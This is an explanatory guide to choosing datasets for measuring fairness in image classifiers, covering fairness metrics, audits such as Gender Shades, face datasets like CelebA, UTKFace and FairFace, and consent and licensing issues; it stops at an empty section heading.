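# Choosing Datasets to Measure Fairness in Image Classifiers

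## What a fairness test of an image classifier measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "dog", "malignant mole" or "blond hair". Nearly all classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on large collections of correctly labeled pictures. A fairness test checks whether a classifier works equally well for different groups of people. The tester runs it on pictures whose correct labels are known, sorts the results by gender, race, age or some other property, and compares the errors across groups.

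Photographs don't come with a record of race or gender, as a spreadsheet of loan applicants may, so somebody has to add that information. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, point out that the people in the pictures seldom supply it themselves. Annotators usually judge from appearance, and their labels are proxies for the real values. Most researchers reuse a public dataset that somebody else has labelled, and their choice of dataset strongly affects what a test will find.

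### One case: blond hair, women and men

A classifier might decide whether the person in a photograph has blond hair. Hair colour is then the *task label*, which is what the classifier has to predict. Gender is the *sensitive attribute*, the property across which the tester compares treatment. A *group* is all the images that share one value of the sensitive attribute, so the women are one group and the men another. A *cell* is all the images that share both a task label and a value of the sensitive attribute. Two hair labels and two genders make four cells, and the cell of blond men is usually the smallest.

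This is a common example in research because CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, has both labels. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,387 blond men among its 162,770 training images, which is under 1%. A statistical link like this between the task label and the sensitive attribute is called a *skew*. If most blond people in the training images are women, anything in a face that suggests a woman becomes weak evidence of blond hair. A network that learns to use this evidence will do well on average but badly on blond men.

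The figures in the following table are invented, and round enough to check by hand.

| | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Blond | 200 | 20 | |
| Blond, and found by the classifier | 180 | 10 | |
| Not blond | 800 | 980 | |
| Not blond, but wrongly flagged as blond | 40 | 10 | |
| Accuracy | 94% | 98% | 4 points |
| Share that the classifier calls blond | 22% | 2% | 20 points |
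| True positive rate (blond people found) | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| False positive rate (others wrongly flagged) | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

### The measures

Write Y for the true task label (1 for blond, 0 for not blond), Ŷ for the classifier's answer and A for the sensitive attribute. For a group a, the last four rows of the table are:

- accuracy: ACC(a) = P(Ŷ = Y | A = a)
- positive rate: PR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)
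- true positive rate: TPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)
- false positive rate: FPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

The common fairness measures follow from these rates, with w for women and m for men:

- accuracy gap: the distance between ACC(w) and ACC(m), here 4 points
- demographic parity difference: the distance between PR(w) and PR(m), here 20 points
- equal opportunity difference: the distance between TPR(w) and TPR(m), here 40 points
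- equalized odds difference: the distance between the true positive rates or between the false positive rates, whichever is larger, here 40 points
- worst-group accuracy: the lowest value of P(Ŷ = Y | Y = y, A = a) in any cell, here 50%

On accuracy the women look worse served, at 94% against 98%. On the true positive rate the men do, at 50% against 90%. Both are correct descriptions of the same classifier. Accuracy in a group is an average over the blond and the non-blond people in it, weighted by how common each is:

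ACC(a) = π(a) × TPR(a) + (1 − π(a)) × (1 − FPR(a))

where π(a) is the share of the group with blond hair. Among the men that share is 2%, so missing half of the blond men costs the classifier a single percentage point. A program that answered "not blond" for every man, without looking at the picture, would also score 98% on the men.

The weights in that average come from the dataset. In a *balanced test set*, every cell has equally many images. On such a set, the same classifier, with the same true and false positive rates, has an accuracy of 92.5% for women and 74.5% for men. The gap changes from 4 points in favour of men to 18 points in favour of women. A gap can also appear when both groups have the same true and false positive rates. If the men had the women's rates of 90% and 5%, accuracy on the original mix of hair colours would be 94.9% for men and 94% for women.

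Real classifiers produce figures much like the invented ones. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models*, Yang and Sun (2024) found that, with one training method on CelebA's blond-hair task, accuracy differed between the genders by 4.4 points and the true positive rate differed by 39.9 points.

Demographic parity ignores the true task label, which makes it a poor guide for hair colour. A perfect classifier would label 20% of the women and 2% of the men blond, a difference of 18 points, so nearly all of the 20-point difference in the table reflects the real difference in how many women and men are blond. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes the general objection that demographic parity rules out the perfect classifier when the task label is more common in one group. It adds that a classifier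 can satisfy demographic parity by choosing well in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selects the same proportion of each.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, while equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. A perfect classifier satisfies both. Hardt and colleagues meant equal opportunity for decisions with an outcome that people want, such as a loan. Hair colour has no such outcome, so the result depends on which answer the tester codes as 1. Coding "not blond" as 1 instead of "blond" reduces the equal opportunity difference in the table from 40 points to 4. The equalized odds difference is 40 points with either coding, which is a good reason to prefer equalized odds for such tasks.

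Even so, the name "equalized odds difference" is used for several calculations. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness, takes the larger of the two differences, as defined above. AIF360, another such toolkit, offers an average of the two with their signs kept, which is 22 points for the invented table. Keeping the signs can hide a disparity, because differences with opposite signs cancel. If a classifier correctly identifies blond women at a rate 10 points higher than blond men, and wrongly flags other women at a rate 10 points lower than other men, it serves women better on both counts, but the average is zero. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) averages the unsigned differences and subtracts the result from 100, so that higher is better, which gives the invented table a score of 78. The abbreviations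 are also easy to confuse, since Yang and Sun use DEO for the equalized odds difference and EOD for the equal opportunity difference.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on how researchers define "group". Sagawa and colleagues use the word for a cell, meaning a combination of task label and attribute, and by their definition the invented classifier scores 50%. Tan and colleagues take the lower of the accuracies for all women and all men, which gives 94%. The cell version is more revealing. A standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in its worst cell. Researchers still use the measure. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), for example, reports it for CelebA and also uses it to decide when to stop training.

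### Auditing a model and comparing methods

Some people run fairness tests to audit a finished model, either their own or a supplier's, and find out how it treats different groups. Others want to know which training technique produces the fairest models, and they train models only to compare techniques.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of image classifiers, tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at two existing benchmarks and found them unsuitable. In one, IJB-A, a US government collection of 500 public figures, about 22 of the people, or 4.4%, were women with darker skin. So they built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked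 these countries for their many female legislators and their range of skin tones. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type using a six-point medical scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru then divided into lighter and darker halves.

Gender is the task label in this audit and skin type the sensitive attribute, so the four columns of error rates below are cells.

| | Overall accuracy | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
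|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Women with darker skin were 21.3% of the people in the benchmark and accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. For Microsoft's program the accuracy gap between lighter and darker skin is 12.2 points. The equalized odds difference is 19.1, because the failures sit mostly with the women. (The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would describe the faces a program *called* female. The published numbers only add up if the rate is the share of each cell that the program got wrong, and the table should be read that way.)

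An audit like this requires only test images. The auditor does not need to see how the model was built, and in this case could not, because the three companies did not disclose their training data.

Comparing techniques also requires a baseline and at least one *mitigation method*. The baseline is *ordinary training*, known in papers as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average error without regard to groups. Mitigation methods are changes to the data, the training or the outputs intended to reduce differences between groups. Sagawa and colleagues studied one called group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the network to minimise error in the cell where its error is highest. When they stopped training early for both methods, this one reached 88.3% accuracy in the worst cell of CelebA, compared with 25.0% for ordinary training, but its average accuracy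 was about three points lower.

A researcher running such an experiment needs a large labelled set for training, a second set for choosing settings such as the stopping point, and a third set that is kept unseen until the final test. This division is called the *split*. The method also needs the sensitive attribute for every training image, because the worst-performing cell cannot be identified without it. The 1,270 parliamentary portraits are excellent for an audit but far too few for this kind of experiment.

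### Four causes of a difference

A measured difference between groups can arise in at least four ways: the training data had too few images of one group, the training data was skewed, the labels are wrong more often for one group, or one group's images are harder to classify. These causes need very different remedies, so it is useful to know which is present. None of the measures above can identify the cause, because they all use only three pieces of information per image: the task label, the sensitive attribute and the classifier's answer. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations with different causes, which most people would also judge differently, can produce identical statistics for these three variables. Finding the cause therefore requires further information, which a dataset may not contain.

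When a classifier does worse on one group, people first suspect that it was trained on too few images of that group. A network can fit rare examples perfectly in training and still fail on new ones. In the CelebA experiment, a network trained the ordinary way classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly even in the worst cell, but only 41.1% of the test images in that cell. To test whether the number of images is the cause, an experimenter can train on all the group's images, then on a tenth of them, keeping the proportion of blond people in each group fixed, and check whether the difference between groups widens. This requires a dataset with enough training images of the group to remove some, so a test set alone cannot provide the evidence, however large it is.

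Skew concentrates errors in the cells that go against the pattern in the training data, as the invented table shows. The classifier misses half of the blond men, and it wrongly flags non-blond women about five times as often as non-blond men. A general shortage of male faces would hurt accuracy on non-blond men too, yet they have the highest accuracy of any cell, at 99%. A test set must have images in every cell to reveal this pattern. To prove that skew is the cause, experimenters need a dataset in which they can vary the skew. This is usually a *constructed dataset*, one whose makers created the skew on purpose. For their Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land.

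Dehdashtian and colleagues distinguish these accidental skews from links that also exist in the world. Removing an accidental link need not reduce accuracy, but making predictions independent of the sensitive attribute will reduce it when the link is real.

Wrong labels can make a test show a difference between groups that the classifier does not have. Suppose 10 of the 20 men labelled blond actually have light brown hair, and those are the 10 the classifier "missed". Its true positive rate for men is then 100%, and the 40-point difference came from labelling errors. To detect such errors, a tester needs a second, independent set of labels for a sample of every cell, including images on which the classifier and the first annotator agreed. Corrected labels exist for a few datasets. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, for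 example, reports results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

The remaining possibility is that one group's images are harder to classify. Faces may be blurred, turned away or badly lit more often in one group than in another, and Buolamwini and Gebru note that default camera settings tend to expose lighter skin better. In their own benchmark, the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the difference in error rates. To check, they looked at the 437 South African portraits alone, which were comparable in resolution to the European ones, had the most consistent lighting and pose, and covered the widest range of skin types. Error rates for darker women in this subset ranged from 23.8% to 36.0%. No program misclassified any of the lighter women, but there were only about 27 of them (6.2% of the subset). This is good evidence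 that image quality does not account for the whole difference, though it does not show what explains the rest. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were scarce in the training data. To support this kind of check, a dataset must record the conditions of each picture or contain a subset in which those conditions are alike across groups.

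Some differences between groups' results would remain even if training were perfect. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked out how the best possible predictor would score under various assumptions about how groups differ. If the task label is equally common in both groups but its visible signs differ, this predictor will not in general have equal true and false positive rates across groups. The same is true when both the label's frequency and its visible signs differ, as is surely normal with faces. A difference between groups' results is therefore a reason to investigate, but only weak evidence that the model was badly made.

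Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the test images so that the groups match on whatever factor the tester suspects, then measuring again. This works only if the dataset records that factor. They also warn that if the dataset's makers selected images based partly on group and label together, the comparison may be invalid unless the tester can describe how the selection worked.

Most benchmark studies do not try to diagnose the causes of unfairness. Tan and colleagues decline to assign causes to their seven datasets because, they say, each dataset mixes several. Yang and Sun complain that nearly all mitigation methods are not based on an understanding of where the unfairness comes from.

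### Whether a dataset is suitable

Few papers explain their choice of datasets. Among those that do, Yang and Sun wanted both faces and other objects, several sensitive attributes and different tasks, and they preferred datasets that earlier studies had used widely. Tan and colleagues first required explicit demographic labels, then considered the field of application, the likely sources of bias and the link to earlier fairness research. These criteria, together with the arithmetic above, suggest six tests.

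- Does every image carry both labels? Without the sensitive attribute there is nothing to compare. Tan and colleagues made one exception, for Waterbirds, where background stands in for a demographic property. They advise caution with it, since its artificial skew may be easier to fix than differences between real groups of people.
- Is every cell filled? With no blond men in the test set, the true positive rate for men is zero divided by zero. With 20 of them, one photograph moves the rate by five points.
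- Are the labels trustworthy? The documentation should tell who assigned them and how. If it does not, relabelling a hundred images from each cell is cheap compared with training a single large model.
- Is the split known? Sagawa and colleagues trained on 162,770 images from CelebA and Yang and Sun on 93,141, for the same blond-hair task. The name of a dataset does not identify the data.
- Is there a difference worth finding? Tan and colleagues kept the sensitive attributes on which models showed a clear disparity. For comparing mitigation methods this is sensible, because no method can shrink a gap that ordinary training does not produce. An auditor who did the same would be choosing the evidence by its result. The attribute to audit is the one that matters to the people affected, even if the difference turns out to be nil.
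- Is the dataset relevant to the use in question? A widely used dataset lets researchers set a new method beside older ones, which is why both studies value precedent. It does little for an auditor, who needs pictures like those the model will meet at work. Buolamwini and Gebru called their own sample optimistic: the legislators had posed, facing the camera, in steady light. They expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

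## Face datasets with age, race and gender labels

Researchers who test classifiers on faces reuse a handful of public datasets, most of which were built for other purposes. CelebA was created for recognising facial attributes such as glasses, UTKFace for simulating ageing, and LFW for recognising people. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed 558 articles on fairness in machine learning and found nine datasets used in ten or more of them. CelebA, used in 16 articles, is the only image dataset among the nine.

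Of the six collections in the table, only FairFace and Face4FairShifts began as fairness datasets.

| | Source | Size | Labels | Who labelled | Make-up | Usual task label; sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Celebrity photographs | 202,599 images of 10,177 people | 40 yes/no attributes, including male and young; no race | A labelling company | More women than men; mostly White | Blond hair; gender |
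| LFWA+ | News photographs (LFW) | 13,233 images of 5,749 people | 40 attributes as in CelebA, plus 30 more | Accounts differ | Mostly White | Gender; race |
| Adience | Flickr | 26,580 images of 2,284 people | Gender, eight age ranges | People, by hand | 86.2% lighter-skinned | Gender; skin type, which others added |
| UTKFace | Web searches and two older face datasets | 23,705 images | Age in years, gender, five race codes | A program, then one person | White 42.5%, Black 19.1%, Indian 16.8%, Asian 14.5%, other 7.1% | Age or gender; race or gender |
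| FairFace | Mostly Flickr | 108,501 images | Age range, gender, seven race categories | Three crowd workers per image | Each race 11% to 19%; 47% women | Gender or age; race or gender |
| Face4FairShifts | CelebA, art and cartoon datasets, web searches | 100,000 images | 15 attributes, including age, gender and race | At least three annotators per image | 30,000 photographs; the rest art, cartoons and sketches | Age; gender or race |

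### CelebA

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, selected about twenty photographs of each of some ten thousand celebrities from an earlier collection, CelebFaces. A "professional labeling company" then labelled every picture for 40 yes/no attributes, such as blond hair, glasses, pointy nose, smiling, male, young and attractive. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) points out that the paper gives no other description of the labelling.

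CelebA's main advantage is that it labels 40 attributes. With gender as the sensitive attribute, a researcher can choose any of the other 39 as the task label, whether its skew is strong or weak. The dataset is also large enough to train a network on.

*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) found that men make up 40% to 60% of most face datasets, and that CelebA has more women than men. The two groups are thus roughly similar in size, and the imbalance is in combinations of gender and other attributes. For example, CelebA has very few blond men. This makes it useful for studying skew, but not for studying a general shortage of one gender's pictures, unless the experimenter removes some.

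CelebA has no race label, so it cannot be used to test whether a classifier treats racial groups differently. Fabris and colleagues list skin tone among its sensitive attributes, presumably because of the attribute "pale skin", but that yes-or-no label does not distinguish racial groups. Age is almost as hard to study in CelebA, because the only age label is whether a person is "young". Kärkkäinen and Joo labelled the race of 3,000 random images from each dataset that lacked race labels, and found that most of the datasets, especially those of celebrities or politicians, consisted largely of White faces.

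CelebA is also somewhat less informative than its size suggests. Liu and colleagues divided the collection by person, so the 20,000 or so test images show only about a thousand people. A rare cell in that test set may contain many pictures of just a few men, and twenty pictures of one man are much weaker evidence than pictures of twenty men. Professional photographers took the pictures, so good results on CelebA are little evidence that a classifier will work on blurred or badly lit phone pictures.

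### LFWA+ and Adience

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is a 2007 collection of news photographs for face recognition research. Several datasets derived from it have confusingly similar names. Liu and colleagues labelled its images with the same 40 attributes as CelebA to make LFWA. They made LFWA+ by hand-labelling 30 more attributes on the test half only. LFW+ is a different set of about 15,000 faces with age, gender and race labels, from *Heterogeneous Face Attribute Estimation* (2017).

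Sources disagree about how the LFWA labels were made. Liu and colleagues credit the company that labelled CelebA, but *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018) reports that Liu and colleagues produced the labels automatically by converting older numerical scores for the LFW images into yes or no. If the survey is right, there is reason to doubt the labels. For *MAAD-Face* (2020), human evaluators checked 100 images for each of 76 older LFW attributes and agreed with the label more than 90% of the time for only five attributes, compared with 14 of 40 in CelebA.

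It is also unclear how many images have a race label. The 40 attributes do not include race, and the additional ones cover only the test half, 6,970 images. Kärkkäinen and Joo nevertheless list LFWA+ as 13,000 faces with race labels, and trained a race classifier on it. On UTKFace, the classifier correctly classified 94.7% of the White faces and 38.0% of the others. Anyone who plans to use LFWA+ for race should first find out which images have the label and where it came from. The collection is also too small and too White to show much about most racial groups.

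Adience consists of Flickr pictures, which makes it closer to everyday photography than CelebA or LFW. It is also the second benchmark that Buolamwini and Gebru rejected, because 86.2% of the people in it have lighter skin, according to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020). Adience can be used to compare gender classification across age ranges, or age estimation between women and men. Adience itself has no race labels, and a comparison by skin type has to rely on the remaining 13.8% of people for the darker-skinned group.

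### UTKFace

UTKFace came from research on face ageing at the University of Tennessee. Zhang, Song and Qi (2017) needed faces of every age to show what a person would look like when older or younger. They combined images from two existing datasets, MORPH and CACD, with images from web searches. Their paper, *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder*, describes 10,670 images, less than half the number in the public version.

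Each file name in UTKFace gives an age from 0 to 116, a gender and one of five race codes: White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others", which includes Hispanic and Middle Eastern people. According to AICIP, the Tennessee research group that distributes the collection for non-commercial research, a program called DEX estimated all three labels and one person then checked them. The ages are therefore estimates, even though they look exact. ETH Zurich's *IMDB-WIKI* page, the source of DEX, describes it as an estimator of apparent age trained on celebrity pictures labelled with age and gender, so it is unclear how DEX could have supplied race.

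The exact-looking ages are still useful, because a researcher can set the cutoff between young and old at any age. UTKFace also covers babies and very old people, and every image has all three demographic labels, so any of them can be the task label and any other the sensitive attribute. But the dataset is small. *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) reports 10,078 White, 4,526 Black, 3,975 Indian, 3,434 Asian and 1,692 other faces. Splitting these by gender and two age classes gives 20 cells, and the test set contains only a fraction of the images in each.

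The "Others" category in UTKFace is hardly usable as a group. Mithila (2026), in *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, trained a network to predict the dataset's race labels. It correctly labelled 94.7% of the Black faces, 90.4% of the White, 83.7% of the Asian and 70.7% of the Indian, but only 13.6% of the "Others". Of the 338 test faces in "Others", it labelled 46 correctly and 137 as White. Mithila attributes this to the category's small size and mixed make-up. Size cannot fully explain the differences between groups, since UTKFace has more Indian faces than Asian ones and the network did worse on the Indian faces. The high accuracy on Black faces partly reflects the network's overuse of that label, since more than a quarter of the faces it labelled Black had a different label in the dataset.

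### FairFace

Kärkkäinen and Joo wanted to build a dataset in which no race dominates. They used a program to find faces in a large public set of Flickr pictures, then labelled a random sample of 7,125 faces to estimate the mix of people in each country's pictures. They used these estimates to adjust how many pictures they took from each country, and left out the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces. A small number of images came from Twitter, newspapers and other websites.

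For each face in FairFace, three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged race, gender and age group. Kärkkäinen and Joo accepted an answer if at least two workers agreed. Otherwise they asked three more, and discarded the picture if these also disagreed. They then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the images where its prediction differed from the label. Discarding disputed faces makes the labels more consistent, but it probably also makes the faces in FairFace easier to classify than those of a random sample of people.

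FairFace is only approximately balanced, and only by race. Krishnan and colleagues used a version with 86,744 training and 10,954 test images, about 10,800 fewer than the total in the original paper. In the training set, each race's share ranges from 10.6% (Middle Eastern) to 19.1% (White). Group sizes vary more when race and gender are combined. For example, there are 2,847 Middle Eastern women and 8,701 White men.

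FairFace is the most suitable of the older collections for comparing gender or age classification across races, and the only one with separate labels for Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian faces. It gives age as a range, so it cannot be used to measure a model's error in years. Any task label based on age must also follow the existing range boundaries, so faces can be divided at age 50 but not at 45. FairFace has only demographic labels and lacks the others that CelebA provides, such as hair colour and glasses.

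### The FairFace experiment

To show the value of their new dataset, FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a ResNet-34 separately on FairFace, UTKFace, CelebA and LFWA+. They then tested how well each trained network could distinguish women from men in pictures from three outside sources: 5,000 faces from tweets in France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela; 8,000 from news outlets; and 8,000 from a collection of protest pictures. ResNet-34 is small by present standards, so the accuracies are mainly of historical interest, but few experiments since have compared the datasets so directly.

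The table gives the percentage of men and of women whom each network classified correctly.

| Men / women | Trained on FairFace | Trained on UTKFace | Trained on CelebA | Trained on LFWA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 96.7 / 95.4 | 92.6 / 86.4 | 82.9 / 95.8 | 94.6 / 68.0 |
| Black | 95.8 / 91.7 | 90.9 / 79.5 | 81.9 / 91.9 | 97.4 / 43.2 |
| East Asian | 87.3 / 93.9 | 84.1 / 82.4 | 65.3 / 93.9 | 82.6 / 68.4 |
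| Southeast Asian | 90.9 / 90.6 | 90.6 / 79.5 | 76.8 / 92.3 | 93.8 / 57.4 |
| Latino | 97.7 / 96.0 | 93.9 / 82.1 | 84.3 / 95.5 | 95.1 / 61.3 |
| Indian | 96.6 / 94.7 | 97.8 / 74.2 | 86.6 / 85.6 | 96.8 / 51.8 |
| Middle Eastern | 99.1 / 94.6 | 94.9 / 73.0 | 92.4 / 87.4 | 98.8 / 63.5 |
| Average of the 14 cells | 94.4 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 76.6 |

The network trained on FairFace has the highest average accuracy, and its accuracy varies least between groups. Other networks are more accurate for several groups, but usually because they favour one answer. The LFWA+ network correctly classifies the gender of 97.4% of Black men but only 43.2% of Black women, so it evidently classifies most Black faces as male. The CelebA network favours female for most races, which is consistent with a training set that has more women than men.

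A larger training set does not explain the result. Kärkkäinen and Joo repeated the training with only 9,000 FairFace images, and the model still classified 92.6% of the outside faces correctly. The model trained on UTKFace got 90.4% right, and the one trained on CelebA, which is more than twenty times as large as the FairFace sample, got 87.0%.

It is less clear that racial balance explains the improvement from training on FairFace, which differs from the other collections in many ways. Its pictures come mainly from ordinary Flickr users, and it includes faces as small as 50 by 50 pixels. When men and women count equally within each race, the gap between the races with the highest and lowest accuracy is 6.3 points for both FairFace and UTKFace, 10.3 for CelebA and 11.0 for LFWA+. So compared with UTKFace, training on FairFace raised accuracy for every race but did not narrow the gap between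 races. It did reduce the gap between women and men. Testing the effect of racial balance itself would require a balanced and an unbalanced training set of the same size from the same source.

The test pictures were also imbalanced. When Kärkkäinen and Joo pool men and women, the UTKFace network is most accurate on Middle Eastern faces, at 93.3%, compared with 91.0% on White faces. When the genders count equally, the order reverses, with 84.0% on Middle Eastern faces and 89.5% on White faces. The pooled figure was high because most of the Middle Eastern people in the test pictures must have been men, whom the network recognised far more often than women. Mechanical Turk workers labelled both FairFace and the outside test pictures, which may have given the FairFace network a small advantage if the workers tended to judge faces in the same way.

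The networks in the experiment were much less accurate on datasets they weren't trained on. On non-White faces, the network trained on UTKFace got 92.5% right in UTKFace and 82.3% in FairFace. The network trained on CelebA got 97.1% right on CelebA as a whole and 78.1% on FairFace's non-White faces. An auditor who tests a model only on images from the dataset it was trained on will probably overestimate its accuracy.

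Krishnan and colleagues later trained five networks on FairFace and tested them on FairFace's own test images. All five did worst on Black women, with an average accuracy of 74.9%, although the training set had more than twice as many Black women as Middle Eastern women, who had the second-highest accuracy among women. In the 2019 experiment, the FairFace network classified 91.7% of Black women correctly and did worst on East Asian men. The two studies used different networks and test images, so we can't tell from them which combination of race and gender fares worst after training on FairFace. The five networks also differed in which gender they classified more accurately. One was more accurate on men in every race, while two others were more accurate on women in every race but one. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that differences in face shape cause the errors on Black women. If so, balancing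 the number of images may not be enough.

### Newer collections

In September 2025, Lin, Li and colleagues published *Face4FairShifts*, a dataset of 100,000 faces in four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) for testing whether a model that is fair in one style stays fair in another. They hired 66 annotators, had at least three label each image, and took the majority answer. A separate team of five checked random samples. The number of labels per image is uncertain because the paper gives 42 in the text and 39 in its tables.

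All 30,000 photographs come from CelebA, which is useful because these CelebA images now have a race label. However, they are all celebrity portraits, and they may already be in the training data of a model trained on CelebA. Several other collections, such as CelebAMask-HQ, CelebA-Spoof and CelebA-Dialog, also reuse CelebA's images, so agreement between results on two of these datasets is much weaker evidence than agreement between results on two unrelated ones.

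Lin and colleagues conclude that their dataset, Face4FairShifts, is a harder benchmark than CelebA, UTKFace, FairFace or a mixture of the last two. They ran five mitigation methods on each, using old age as the task label and gender or race as the sensitive attribute. Most methods had their lowest accuracy and largest differences between groups on Face4FairShifts. With gender as the sensitive attribute, the demographic parity difference was 7.1 to 9.2 points on Face4FairShifts and 1.8 to 7.1 points on the others.

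The demographic parity difference is weak support for this, because it also depends on how common old age is in each group's pictures. The comparison doesn't include a network with ordinary training, so it can't show how much any of the methods helped. Lin and colleagues see it as an advantage that the methods score more alike on their dataset than on others, but that makes the dataset less useful for finding the best method.

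Their evidence on changes of style is better. In another experiment they trained networks to recognise gender in three of the styles and tested them on the fourth. Ordinary training reached 79.0% on average, compared with 87.9% on FairFace when the test images showed a race absent from training. An unfamiliar style is evidently harder than an unfamiliar race, and none of the older collections allows this test. The same experiment with old age as the task label shows that high accuracy can be misleading. Group distributionally robust optimisation, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, reached 88.2% accuracy but found almost none of the old people. Its F-score, which combines the share of old people found with the share of "old" answers that are correct, was 3.75 out of 100.

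The drawings in Face4FairShifts matter little for most audits, because the model will be used only on photographs. An artist also chooses a cartoon character's gender and race, and a model that gets them wrong has not treated any person unfairly. The dataset is worth adding to test whether a mitigation method still works on unfamiliar kinds of images. Researchers still use older collections, such as UTKFace in Mithila's 2026 study of bias in classifiers.

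### Face recognition datasets

Racial Faces in the Wild has race labels and is often listed with these collections, but it is meant for face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A verification system converts each photograph into a list of numbers and classifies the two as the same person if the similarity between the lists exceeds a threshold. The correct answer therefore applies to a pair of images rather than to a single image, as an attribute classifier's task label does.

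A fairness test of face verification compares how often the system fails to match two pictures of the same person, and how often it wrongly matches pictures of two different people, in each racial group. These rates do not measure whether a classifier can recognise blond hair or estimate age equally well across those groups. A verification system might distinguish Black women from one another perfectly while a gender classifier labels many of them as men.

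According to Fabris and colleagues, Racial Faces in the Wild consists of celebrity pictures from an older collection, MS-Celeb-1M, which a program sorted into four categories: Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African. The BUPT datasets were made the same way and supply one to two million images for training verification systems. Race is their only demographic label, so a tester interested in hair colour, gender or age would first have to label the images, as Liu and colleagues did with LFW.

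## Consent, licences and withdrawn datasets

The pictures in Racial Faces in the Wild come from MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft took down in 2019. Before downloading a face dataset, a tester should find out whether the people in it agreed to be included, what the licence allows and whether the makers still distribute it.

### Whether the people pictured agreed

The people pictured in datasets used for fairness tests usually did not consent to being included. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compares 27 such datasets. Most came from the web, either directly or through an older scraped collection. Seven had been withdrawn by their makers, and only four mention consent. The comparison comes from Sony AI, which was releasing a competing dataset, but others can easily check the counts.

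Even when the documentation mentions consent, it may not specify what people consented to. The makers of the Chicago Face Database and of Casual Conversations v2, a collection of videos, obtained people's consent but give no details of how. The makers of Dollar Street give details, but they did not list AI development among the purposes of the collection.

A Creative Commons licence gives permission to copy a picture, and it comes from the copyright owner, who is normally the photographer. The person in the picture may know nothing about it, so the licence does not establish their consent, though Xiang and colleagues find that many dataset developers think it does. This problem affects Adience and FairFace, which consist mostly or entirely of Flickr pictures. Datasets with "celebrity" in their names may also include people who are not public figures. According to Fortune (2019), MS-Celeb-1M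 included journalists and privacy researchers who had no idea they were in it.

### What the licence allows

Many face datasets are licensed for non-commercial research only. Some newer ones allow evaluation but not training, which is enough for an audit but rules out most comparisons of mitigation methods.

| | Terms | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | Non-commercial research; no redistribution of the data or derivatives | The licence disappeared with the website |
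| DukeMTMC | No commercial use | Government use is not "commercial" |
| LFW | No licence; a disclaimer, added in 2019, against judging commercial suitability by it | The disclaimer has no legal force |
| FHIBE | Fairness evaluation and bias mitigation only | No ordinary training; several kinds of system excluded |

A non-commercial licence, such as the one for UTKFace, leaves it unclear whether a company's auditor may use the dataset to test a product before its sale. Such testing does not train a model, but it is hard to describe as non-commercial research. The auditor should ask the dataset's makers or a lawyer, and not assume the use is permitted because other companies have published results on the same data.

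In practice, people often ignore these terms. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) found 21 GitHub repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Only three carried the dataset's non-commercial restriction, and the other 18 had licences that permit commercial use. They also found four commercial systems that advertised their scores on LFW.

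It is unclear whether a dataset's licence also binds the models trained on it. Users asked the makers of PyTorch and Keras, two popular software libraries that supply networks trained on non-commercial data. Representatives of both thought using these networks was generally allowed but would not give an official answer. Peng and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as tentative and anecdotal. The question matters to anyone comparing mitigation methods, because many experiments start from a network someone else trained.

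### Whether the makers still offer it

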